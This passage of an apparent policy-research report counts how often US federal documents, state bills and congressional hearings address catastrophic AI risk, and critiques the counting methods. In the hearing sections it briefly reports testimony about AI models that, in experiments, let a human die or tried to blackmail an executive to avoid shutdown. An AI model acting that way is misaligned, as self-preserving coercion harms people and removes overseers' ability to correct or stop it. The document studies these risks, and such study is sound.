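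The study's cut-off date falls about halfway through the current Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), so the study omits later bills and the executive order on AI innovation and security that the White House issued in June 2026. The order directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). Including it would almost certainly raise the count for system security by one, but might not change the count for loss of control.

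### Breadth and depth

The table gives Hung and colleagues' counts for the five subdomains closest to the three definitions of catastrophic risk, followed by four others for comparison. "Treatment in substance" means good coverage on their three-point scale. "Depth" is the second count as a share of the first.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in substance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
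| AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and mass harm (4.3) | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| System security (2.2) | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Lack of robustness (7.3) | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Privacy (2.1) | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination (1.1) | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Inequality and worse jobs (6.2) | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralization (6.1) | 21 | 1 | 5% |

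These documents usually treat risks briefly. None of the 24 risks has a depth above 50%, and more than half have a depth below one third. System security has the greatest breadth, but nearly four in five of the documents that mention it fall short of good coverage. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for a roadmap for monitoring security vulnerabilities but give no criteria for assessing those vulnerabilities.

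They suggest that risks get more coverage, and are more likely to get detailed coverage, when they fit an established area of regulation such as privacy or cybersecurity. This fits the figures for breadth. It fits the figures for depth less well, since privacy and system security have about the same depth as AI pursuing its own goals. A document that raises loss of control is about as likely to propose detailed measures as one that raises privacy, but far fewer documents raise it. (With only 38 documents, though, reclassifying four of them would move the depth by more than 10 percentage points.)

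The counts give some support to both sides of the dispute over which risks get too much attention. Critics who think catastrophic risk draws attention away from discrimination and jobs could point out that weapons and mass harm appear in more documents than unfair discrimination, and in three times as many as inequality and worse jobs. Advocates of more attention to catastrophic risk could answer that only 10 documents in six years set out substantive measures against AI systems that pursue their own goals.

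The critics' comparison is weaker than it looks, because the weapons category also includes ordinary malware and autonomous weapons. Because three in five documents in the corpus mention national security, many of the 112 may be about drones or protecting military networks.

A low count also doesn't mean that the government manages a risk badly. Hung and colleagues warn that general laws, sector regulators, states and private standards may already provide protection that their corpus doesn't cover. They offer several possible reasons for thin coverage, though a passage's length isn't enough to tell which is right. Drafters may want to keep rules flexible, avoid duplicating existing ones, or stay within the limits of their own technical knowledge, or they may be acknowledging a risk only for show.

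### The share under each definition

If subdomain 7.1 represents loss of control, the share under the narrow definition is 38 out of 684 (5.6%) for mentions and 10 (1.5%) for substantive treatment.

The middle definition draws on three subdomains, and one document can belong to all of them. If $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the three counts and $U$ is the number of documents in at least one subdomain, then

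$$\max(n_1, n_2, n_3) \;\le\; U \;\le\; n_1+n_2+n_3$$

The lower limit applies if the largest group contains the other two, and the upper limit if no document is in more than one group. $U$ is therefore between 123 and 273 for mentions, and between 48 and 98 for substantive treatment. The same reasoning gives limits for the wide definition, except that the five counts of mentions add up to more than the 684 documents in the corpus, so the upper limit for mentions is 684.

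| Definition | Subdomains | Mention | Substantive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7.1 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 7.1, 7.2, 4.3 | 18.0–39.9% | 7.0–14.3% |
| Wide | 7.1, 7.2, 4.3, 2.2, 7.3 | at least 48.5% | 10.7–35.4% |

The highest figure that the totals guarantee, 48.5%, is 33 times the lowest, and both come from the same documents and the same classifier.

The true figure for middle-definition mentions is probably well below 39.9%, because the categories overlap by design. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that helps somebody synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the three codes were statistically independent, about 35% of documents would have at least one. Documents with one code are probably more likely than others to have another, so the true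 figure should be lower than 35%.

A patient reader could work out the exact figure from the scores for individual documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online tool. Hung and colleagues' paper gives only totals, and the downloadable AGORA dataset has AGORA's own tags but not the MIT scores.

The middle definition also requires a very large harm, so the share of documents that meet it could be smaller than the share coded to at least one of the three subdomains. If 18% of documents were coded to at least one, but a third of those concerned battlefield drones or everyday malware, only 12% would meet the definition. The lower limit of 18.0% therefore applies to the coded share, not to the share that meets the definition.

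Combining codes also combines their false positives. If the model wrongly assigned each of the three codes to 2% of irrelevant documents, and these errors were independent, about 6% of irrelevant documents would have at least one code. False positives probably inflate the combined total somewhat, because the model tends to mistake governance language for coverage of a risk. Missed documents would lower it, but nobody has published an estimate of either error rate for these codes.

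The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud. If the model's instructions had the same swap, the middle share would be 23.4–46.9% for mentions and 9.1–16.4% for substantive treatment. The narrow share would stay the same.

That is unlikely, since the same research group gave the correct description of weapons to the experts in its 2025 survey. A little doubt remains because only 20% of the documents coded as fraud mention finance, which seems low, although the fraud category also covers cheating in education and humiliating sexual images. Reading a dozen of these documents would settle the matter.

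Under the middle definition, the evidence suggests that between a fifth and a third of federal AI documents mention a relevant category and about a tenth discuss one in substance. A severity test would lower both figures. On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that federal AI policy ignores catastrophic risk, but much closer to the truth to say that it ignores loss of control.

### What Congress has enacted

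The Emerging Technology Observatory analyzed 147 laws that Congress passed up to March 2025. If Hung and colleagues' corpus includes all of them, they make up about 21% of it. The rest would be bills, regulations, executive orders, agency documents and later laws.

Most of the 147 enactments come from the annual defence acts and apply to national security. Each section of an act counts as one enactment, so the total is a poor measure of how often Congress voted on AI.

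The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the enactments mostly commission studies, call for evaluations, support research and training, bring people together, or order further governance documents. One section of the 2021 defence act, for example, requires the Coast Guard to regularly assess unmanned boats and satellite tracking of ships, and report on how they affect its missions. Very few enactments set performance requirements for AI systems, and few create pilot programmes or new institutions.

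A duty to write a report binds the agency that must write it, not the companies that develop AI. These laws contain many binding provisions, but counting them would reveal little about whether Congress had placed any limits on developers.

About twice as many of the enactments address risk factors, such as poor security or unreliability, as address harms. More propose ways to support or organise work on AI than address either. The Observatory thinks this may mean that Congress is more interested in using AI than in preventing its downsides. Another possible explanation is that many of the enactments are defence acts, which mainly instruct and fund the Defense Department. Rules for commercial AI developers fit less easily in such acts than an order to study military drones does. Members who wanted such rules may have put them in separate bills that never passed. Comparing the enactments with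 the AI bills that failed would help to test this.

The analysis can't measure the share of attention given to catastrophic risk, because AGORA's tags don't separate catastrophes from smaller harms. Harm to health or safety is among the most common harms in the enactments. Examples include the appropriate use of drones and autonomous weapons, guidance on human oversight, and an investigation of how AI affects children's cognitive development.

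People assigned these tags, so the tags aren't subject to the language model's errors, but annotators can disagree. When Arnold and colleagues had two teams separately annotate the same 21 documents, agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.83 overall and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the codes.

### Comparing coverage with experts' concern

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues in the MIT group surveyed 272 experts about the same 24 risks to measure which ones deserve attention. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. After each round, participants saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

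Hung and colleagues use the experts' ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk. They convert a rating $v$ from 1 to 5 into a number between 0 and 1 and subtract the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{v-1}{4} - \frac{\text{documents that mention both the risk and the sector}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}$$

The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which gives a value of 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8. Hung and colleagues get a single figure for each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. Finance has the largest figure. In a second version that takes depth into account, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

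An extremely vulnerable sector would have zero divergence only if every document on the risk mentioned it. Hung and colleagues treat the scores as a relative ranking of sectors and don't propose zero divergence as a target.

The scores also can't show whether a risk gets enough attention overall, because they start from the documents that mention it. If the 38 documents on AI pursuing its own goals were reduced to four with the same mix of sectors, the divergences for that risk would stay the same.

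For catastrophic risk, it makes more sense to compare the number of documents on each risk with the experts' estimates of how likely that risk is to cause a catastrophe. The table shows these estimates for the five years to 2030, assuming governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of catastrophe | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in substance |
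|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

The experts thought catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals somewhat less likely than catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but federal documents mention it less than a third as often. The gap is wider for power centralization, which only one document discusses in substance. If the experts' estimates are the standard, there is a stronger case that the federal government neglects power centralization than that it neglects loss of control.

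The count for competitive dynamics may be too high. The category covers races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, but a document that urges the United States to stay ahead of China uses much of the same vocabulary without necessarily treating the race as a danger.

One good reason not to treat the experts' estimates as the correct standard is how they define catastrophe. The threshold is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The death threshold is 20,000 times as high as the one in California's legal definition, but the financial threshold is only 100 times as high. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and that the thresholds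 might not be equivalent.

The panel also put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, whereas forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of that gap could come from the tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one case required 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that some biases may inflate experts' judgments.

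One such bias could arise because experts estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people who specialise in a risk have usually already decided that it is worth worrying about. This could raise the estimates for every risk, and could raise some more than others.

When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, they agreed much less than the severity ratings might suggest. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Researchers comparing documents with "expert concern" would therefore identify different neglected risks depending on which question they used.

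The panel's averages also don't firmly establish which of the two top-ranked risks is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The 95% intervals overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

The two studies also aren't fully independent, because they share several researchers and a taxonomy. Any poorly defined category could therefore affect both. Power centralization is arguably one, since it combines authoritarian takeovers with an unfair distribution of benefits. Experts may rate the risk of takeovers while the model searches documents for unfair distribution, in which case part of the gap between concern and coverage would come from how the category is defined.

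Even an accurate estimate of each risk wouldn't show what share of documents should address it, because one well-enforced statute may do more than fifty provisions requesting studies. How far government action would reduce the risk matters more. The experts thought pragmatic, cost-effective measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and 8 for AI pursuing its own goals. These reductions are similar, although federal documents mention the first two risks about three times as often as the third. But Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

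## What US state AI bills address

State legislators introduce far more AI bills than members of Congress do. Several organisations count the state bills, and their totals for 2025 range from 210 to 1,208. Only about seven of that year's bills regulate frontier models, so the share devoted to catastrophic risk depends mostly on which other bills each organisation counts.

### What each tracker includes

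The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) compiles a list of AI bills every year. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn of Virginia Commonwealth University, combines the lists for 2019 to 2024 and finds 888 bills, of which legislators approved 142. More than half of the 888 date from 2024. A bill can have several topics, though about half have only one. The most common topic is government use of AI (296 bills), followed by private-sector use (264), studies and task forces (169) and "responsible use" (138), which covers rules against discrimination. There is no topic for frontier models or catastrophic risk.

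*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts the 1,033 bills on NCSL's 2025 list into 18 topics, again with none for catastrophic risk. SB 53 would probably count as private-sector use, along with bills on ordinary business software. The size of that topic is unclear. The report's chart gives it 10.5%, or about 108 bills, but *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025. The chart may count only one topic per bill.

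Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that advises on data policy, also keep their own narrower list of 210 bills from 2025 that could affect companies developing or using AI. They leave out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and whole subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They include bills on government use if these are likely to impose requirements on private suppliers.

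MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, has one of the broadest rules for what counts as an AI bill. The count in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, task forces and budget items that encourage investment in AI. MultiState found 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 145 laws in 2025. These totals change over time, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), last updated that November, listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws for the year.

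Other counts of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 vary just as much. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number at roughly 100. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159, according to its director (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, had found 73 by late October, out of nearly 600 bills.

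Most of these differences probably come from how people define "AI-related". CAID (2026), which runs another state tracker, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021, but AI is the main subject of only 38.

People sometimes cite a figure of over 1,200 active state AI bills for 2026. It probably comes from MultiState's count of 1,208 bills introduced in 2025, many of which were no longer active in 2026. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session, 21 don't carry bills over, so unfinished bills there had to start again. The 2026 total is also higher. The law firm Goodwin (2026) gives more than 1,500 bills "under consideration", and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives more than 1,500 introduced. These counts can differ in what they include, because a bill introduced in 2025 may still be under consideration in 2026.

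### The frontier bills

Gluck and colleagues are the most useful source for a numerator because they have separate categories for frontier and foundation models (2.9%) and AI safety (5.4%). They describe their scheme as capturing each bill's primary focus, but the figures can't be percentages of 210 bills, because the smallest category, at 0.4%, would be less than one bill. All the published percentages fit a total of about 239 labels, so some bills probably have more than one label.

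If so, seven bills have the frontier label and 13 have the AI safety label. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have both, so between 13 and 18 bills have at least one. The AI safety label is looser and includes, for example, a California bill that would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

The table lists the frontier laws and the main frontier bills from 2024 to mid-2026. Gluck and colleagues and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name most of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares six of them in detail.

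| Bill | Year | Outcome by early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | passed both chambers; the governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | law |
| New York RAISE Act (A 6453 / S 6953) | 2025 | law |
| Rhode Island H 5224 | 2025 | not enacted |
| Illinois HB 3506 | 2025 | not enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 2025–26 | not close to approval |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | 2026 | pending |
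| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | passed the legislature |
| Illinois SB 3312 / HB 4799 | 2026 | not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3261 | 2026 | not enacted |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | 2026 | not enacted |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | 2026 | not enacted |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | stalled |
| New York S 8828 / A 9449 | 2026 | law; amends the RAISE Act |

The years given are when the bills were before the legislature. In 2026, Connecticut also adopted the California and New York model's whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, but not its duties to assess risks or report incidents.

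### One numerator, many shares

The next table divides Gluck and colleagues' numbers for 2025 by four different totals.

| Source of the total | Bills | Frontier label (7 bills) | Frontier or AI safety label (13–18 bills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 3.3% | 6.2–8.6% |
| Transparency Coalition | about 600 | 1.2% | 2.2–3.0% |
| NCSL | 1,033 | 0.7% | 1.3–1.7% |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 0.6% | 1.1–1.5% |

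The numerator and denominator come from different trackers, which is usually risky because the wider corpus may contain relevant bills that the narrower one left out. The risk is fairly small here because any bill that regulates frontier developers affects private companies and so meets Gluck and colleagues' inclusion rule. The bills they exclude are mostly about subjects like elections and schools, though they may have missed a few relevant ones.

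The shares of enacted laws differ even more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are 2 of the 159 laws that Brennen reports for 2025, or 1.3%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws, of which the two frontier laws are 1.4%. Only 28 of the 144 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and the two laws are 7% of those. Gluck and colleagues count as enacted 20 bills that directly affect industry, including nine that were still waiting for a governor's decision. The two laws are 10% of these 20.

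Deepfakes account for much of the gap between the 10% and the 1.4%. MultiState found that 67 of the 144 laws restrict them, often through criminal law, which Gluck and colleagues leave out. The 10% is a reasonable figure to use for how states regulate AI companies, and the 1.4% for everything legislators do about AI.

In 2025, frontier bills made up a larger share of the AI laws MultiState counted than of the AI bills. Two of the seven frontier bills became law, compared with 12% of all AI bills. With so few frontier bills, this difference could easily be chance, and the 2024 figures show the opposite. That year SB 1047 was the only frontier bill among 635 AI bills (0.2%), and none of the 99 that became law was a frontier bill.

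For 2026, the table of frontier bills has nine proposals if each pair of numbers counts once. That is about 0.6% of 1,500, and a complete list would give a somewhat higher figure. The share of laws is harder to state. Brennen counts 109 AI laws by 1 July. The frontier share of these is zero if only new frontier regimes qualify, 0.9% if New York's amendment does, and 1.8% if Connecticut's whistleblower provision does too. (This assumes that the 109 include both.)

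### Copied, paired and carried-over bills

Massachusetts S 2630 reproduces the text of California's law. A study of attention should count both, because legislators in Massachusetts have to decide for themselves whether to take up the subject. A study of new ideas in AI policy could reasonably count them as one.

Companion bills are identical bills in the two chambers of one legislature, each with its own number. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists them as pairs, such as Virginia's HB 797 and SB 384, but a tracker that counted bill numbers would count each pair as two bills. In the 2026 list, New York's amendment has a number in each chamber, and Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799 appear to be another pair, so the nine proposals have eleven numbers. Counting numbers instead of proposals would raise the frontier share from 0.6% to 0.7% if the total of 1,500 stayed the same. Counting numbers distorts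 the share when pairing is more common in one subject or state than another. If every AI bill had a companion, the numerator and denominator would both double and the share wouldn't change.

Matching the pairs takes some care. In one table, Gluck and colleagues give the RAISE Act's number as S 6453, which combines the Senate's letter with the Assembly bill's number. A program that matched bills by number would treat that entry as a separate bill.

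In states with two-year sessions, the same bill can appear in two annual counts. Michigan's HB 4668, for example, is in both Gluck and colleagues' report for 2025 and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's review of the 2026 session. It should be counted in both years when measuring pending bills, but only once when measuring introductions. In states where bills don't carry over, a sponsor who tries again has to file a new bill, so a rise in introductions from one year to the next can come partly from refiled proposals.

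Amendments also cause laws to be counted twice. Plural Policy (2026), another tracking company, lists New York's S 8828 among the new laws of 2026 and describes it as establishing a framework for developers of frontier models. But S 8828 amends the RAISE Act, so adding the 2025 and 2026 counts would give New York two frontier laws.

### Bills on catastrophe and child safety

Four of the 2026 bills combine duties on catastrophic risk with duties to protect children: Illinois SB 3261, Nebraska LB 1083, Tennessee HB 1898 and Utah HB 286. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes them as building on the California and New York laws. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a substitute version of HB 286, would require developers of certain models to publish a public safety plan, a child protection plan and summaries of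 their risk assessments.

Single-label coding is much more likely to distort the count of a rare subject than that of a common one. A coder could put HB 286 under frontier models because of the companies it covers, under child safety because of half of its plans, or under transparency because of its title. If all four bills went under child safety, the number of frontier proposals in 2026 would fall from nine to five and the share from 0.6% to 0.3%. If they all went under frontier models, the child safety count would hardly change, since state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots alone that year, many of them to protect minors.

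With multi-label coding, the four bills count towards both subjects, but only if the labels include the kind of harm. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, marks the type of system each bill covers and a dozen possible duties, such as assessments and incident reports. None of those duties distinguishes a plan to prevent bioweapons from a plan to protect children.

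Combining child protection with frontier AI provisions may be partly tactical. Brennen notes that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws listed child safety among the areas the federal government should leave to the states. This gave sponsors who worried about federal opposition a reason to add child protection to a frontier bill. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) still called Utah's bill "unfixable". There is also evidence that the interest in children was genuine. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that both child-safety groups and AI experts had extensive input into the bill. Coders shouldn't try to separate these motives, because a count of texts can't distinguish them.

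### Whether bill counts measure attention

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn think the number of proposed bills is probably a good indicator of how much attention AI gets from legislators, and in which areas, but their own figures give a reason to doubt this. Between 2019 and 2024, New York legislators proposed 128 AI bills and approved 3. Utah legislators approved 8, or 89% of those they proposed, so they must have proposed about 9. By this measure, AI got about 14 times as much attention in New York as in Utah. It seems more likely that New York legislators introduce many bills they don't expect to pass.

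Frontier bills also seem to take much more work than most. SB 1047 drew strong industry opposition before Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a working group, which published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025, and the bill's sponsor returned with SB 53. CSIS recounts that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require hiring outside auditors, then removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* reports that the Software & Information Industry Association opposed the California bill and that NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. She signed it on the condition that legislators later amend it to closely match California's text.

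Utah's HB 286 left committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS. Federal officials then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026, in a letter obtained by Axios. The bill stalled, as reported in UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), and never became law. Counting only laws would leave out both HB 286 and SB 1047, while counting all bills would give HB 286 the same weight as a bill nobody discussed.

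States enacted 67 deepfake laws in 2025. MultiState calls restrictions on deepfakes by far the most popular AI laws of recent years, but it describes two frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as "headline-grabbing". That suggests frontier laws got more press coverage per law, though this is one firm's impression and not a count of articles. The trackers' totals don't include hearing time, amendments or lobbying, so they can't show how much more work a typical frontier law took.

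It is possible to calculate how much more it would have to be. If each of the two frontier laws took $w$ times as much effort as each of the other 142 laws in MultiState's count, their share of the total effort would be

$$\frac{2w}{2w + 142}$$

This is 1.4% with $w = 1$, 6.6% with $w = 5$, and 12.3% with $w = 10$. Each frontier law would have to take about 33 times as much effort as a deepfake law to match the 67 deepfake laws combined. That ratio seems high for time in the legislature, because every deepfake law also had to be drafted and voted on, but it may be realistic for lobbying and press coverage.

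The formula treats all 142 other laws as routine, which probably makes the frontier share too high. There were long fights over other subjects too. Colorado's legislators argued for years over their 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before scaling it back in 2026, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Pluribus News reports that an AI bill of rights in Florida, a priority of Governor DeSantis, stalled after reported opposition from the Trump administration. A measure that weights frontier bills by the conflict around them needs to weight these bills the same way.

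A fair test would compare a random sample of deepfake bills with the frontier bills from the same states and years. For each bill, a researcher would count the hearings, the amended versions, the organisations that lobbied on it and the news stories that named it. Even 30 deepfake bills would be enough to tell whether $w$ is closer to 2 or to 20.

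## What legislators say in hearings and debates

Legislators can talk about a risk without introducing a bill on it. Transcripts of hearings and debates record attention that a count of bills misses, such as a question to a witness or a speech in a debate that ends without a vote. But speech is harder to count than bills, because a transcript isn't divided into obvious items and much of it comes from people who hold no office.

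### Units of speech

A researcher can count hearings, speakers, speaking turns or sentences, and the choice matters even for a single hearing. On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on competition with China over AI. Three witnesses testified and 14 members spoke, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The table shows how many of them raised the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system.

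| Unit | Total | Raised loss of control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Witnesses | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Members who spoke | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Witnesses and members together | 17 | 6 | 35% |

The four members were two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda, and two Republicans, Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran.

A program can easily count speaking turns, but interruptions inflate the count. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts a British speaker's remarks again if someone else spoke in between. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, colleagues interrupted the opening speech five times, so this method would count it six times. A turn can also be meaningless by itself. Krishnamoorthi asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whether a model in one of the company's experiments had let a human die to save itself. Clark's last turn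 in the exchange was the single word "Correct". The Helsinki project found that sentences can also be meaningless when taken out of their speeches.

Researchers who study everything a parliament discusses often use larger units. *The Increased Effect of Elections and Changing Prime Ministers on Topics Discussed* (2021) classifies the Australian parliament's record a day at a time. *Transfer Topic Labeling with Domain-Specific Knowledge Base* (2018) merges everything a British MP said in a session into one text. The House of Commons averaged about 50,000 contributions a year, so with 650 MPs each text would combine about 76 contributions, and one remark about catastrophic risk could easily be missed. *Complex Politics* (2015) keeps speeches separate and reports the fraction of speeches that discuss each topic, which is much closer to an attention share.

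Counts should separate witnesses' words from members' words, whatever the unit. In the June hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss of control, and Clark described an experiment in which his company's model tried to blackmail an executive. Their statements show what an advocate and a developer wanted Congress to hear. A count that included witnesses could rise because a committee invited different ones, even if its members were no more interested in the subject.

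Stanford HAI's count of witnesses is useful because invitations are evidence of attention. But invitations mainly reflect the interests of the few people who draw up the witness list, and a member may spend the whole hearing asking about something else.

Members also repeat what witnesses say. Tokuda's question about loss of control began with Beall's testimony, and Dunn's came from Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi raised the subject in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Coders could record whether a witness prompted a remark, because unprompted remarks are better evidence of a member's own priorities.

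Coders also need to know how explicit a remark must be to count. *Regulating AI* (2026), which looks for risks in reports by state legislatures' AI committees, counts "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" but not "data privacy is important". Under that rule, a question from Representative Ro Khanna about mandatory outside checks on high-risk AI wouldn't count, since he didn't name a risk. The rule probably misses some concern about catastrophe, but coders don't have to guess what a speaker had in mind.

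### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Their subjects ranged from general principles for regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

Leach used thematic analysis, a method of reading closely for recurring ideas, to study how the technology industry influences senators' understanding of AI. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos about the shared understandings of AI that emerged.

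The three understandings were that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building it. Leach's term for the last is AI nationalism. Leach argues that industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators took them up, often without the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

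Existential risk isn't one of the themes, although the witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It comes up within the other themes. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said he didn't expect a pause to happen. Leach uses these remarks as an example of belief in inevitability, but a coder looking for catastrophic risk might have flagged them too. Leach cites Russell mainly for his estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

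The study can't provide an attention share, and Leach doesn't try to calculate one. The paper gives representative examples of each theme but doesn't report how many passages fit each theme or how many fit none. No second person coded the hearings, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Calculating a share would require coding all 15 hours of speech. At 150 words a minute, that is 135,000 words, or roughly 3,400 passages of 40 words. Coding one passage a minute would take about a week and a half of full-time work.

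The count of industry witnesses depends on definitions. Leach writes in one place that ten of the sixteen participants were industry witnesses, but the paper's appendix lists 21 participants. Eight of these (38%) have only a current industry label. Including former employees and academics with industry ties raises the number to 13 (62%). Bengio is one of the 13, so an industry label doesn't always mean that a witness argued the industry's case.

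### Scoring every member of Congress

A blogger tried to cover all of Congress for a few hundred dollars, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a competition with China.

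GPT-4o was instructed to give the highest existential risk scores to politicians who think AI endangers all of humanity, not just the United States. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they did not treat China as relevant, 50 if they cited it as one factor among several, and 100 if it was their only motive and they described an AI race as a serious concern.

The blogger concluded that about 20 members of Congress, or roughly 4% of the 535, took AGI seriously. Excluding the 151 members from whom Claude found no substantial statements on AI raises the share to about 5%.

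Taking AGI seriously isn't the same as worrying about catastrophe. The published list has 21 names, and the blogger describes them as follows.

| Concern about AI safety | Members | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, or mostly | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Partly or possibly | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No, or not necessarily | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Most members in the last row worried about losing a race to China. If only the first two rows count as attention to catastrophic risk, the share of Congress falls from 4% to between 2% and 3%.

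The blogger plotted the scores against a measure of each member's ideology and saw no obvious party divide in how seriously members took AGI. The list's almost even split, with 11 Democrats and independents and 10 Republicans, helps explain this. On existential risk, most of the highest scorers were Democrats, though the blogger thought the plot looked mostly like noise. Members of both parties often raised China, but the most conservative members were more likely to focus only on China.

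The blogger acknowledged that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that scores from a language model are noisy. The blogger checked many of the quotations, found at least one minor mistake, and thought a sample of the scores looked reasonable. These checks are weaker than the comparison with human coders that such scores need.

The amount of evidence per member also varies, and for members who rarely talk about AI, a single question can decide the score. Tokuda made the list based on very few statements, and the one quoted is her question at the June 2025 hearing. Dunn isn't on the list, although he asked at the same hearing whether he should worry about a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off.

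The scores measure opinions, not attention. A senator who gave ten speeches dismissing existential risk would score near zero, while one who made a single alarmed remark in an interview could score near the top. The scores are useful for finding members who are worried. To measure what share of members' statements on AI concern catastrophic risk, a researcher would need all of those statements, including the routine ones.

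### A rogue AI army in an argument about China

Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, played a clip from *The Matrix* during his opening statement in June 2025. He said it showed the last humans fighting a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control, and he described the army as a form of AGI. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It is unclear whether "which" refers to China or to AGI.

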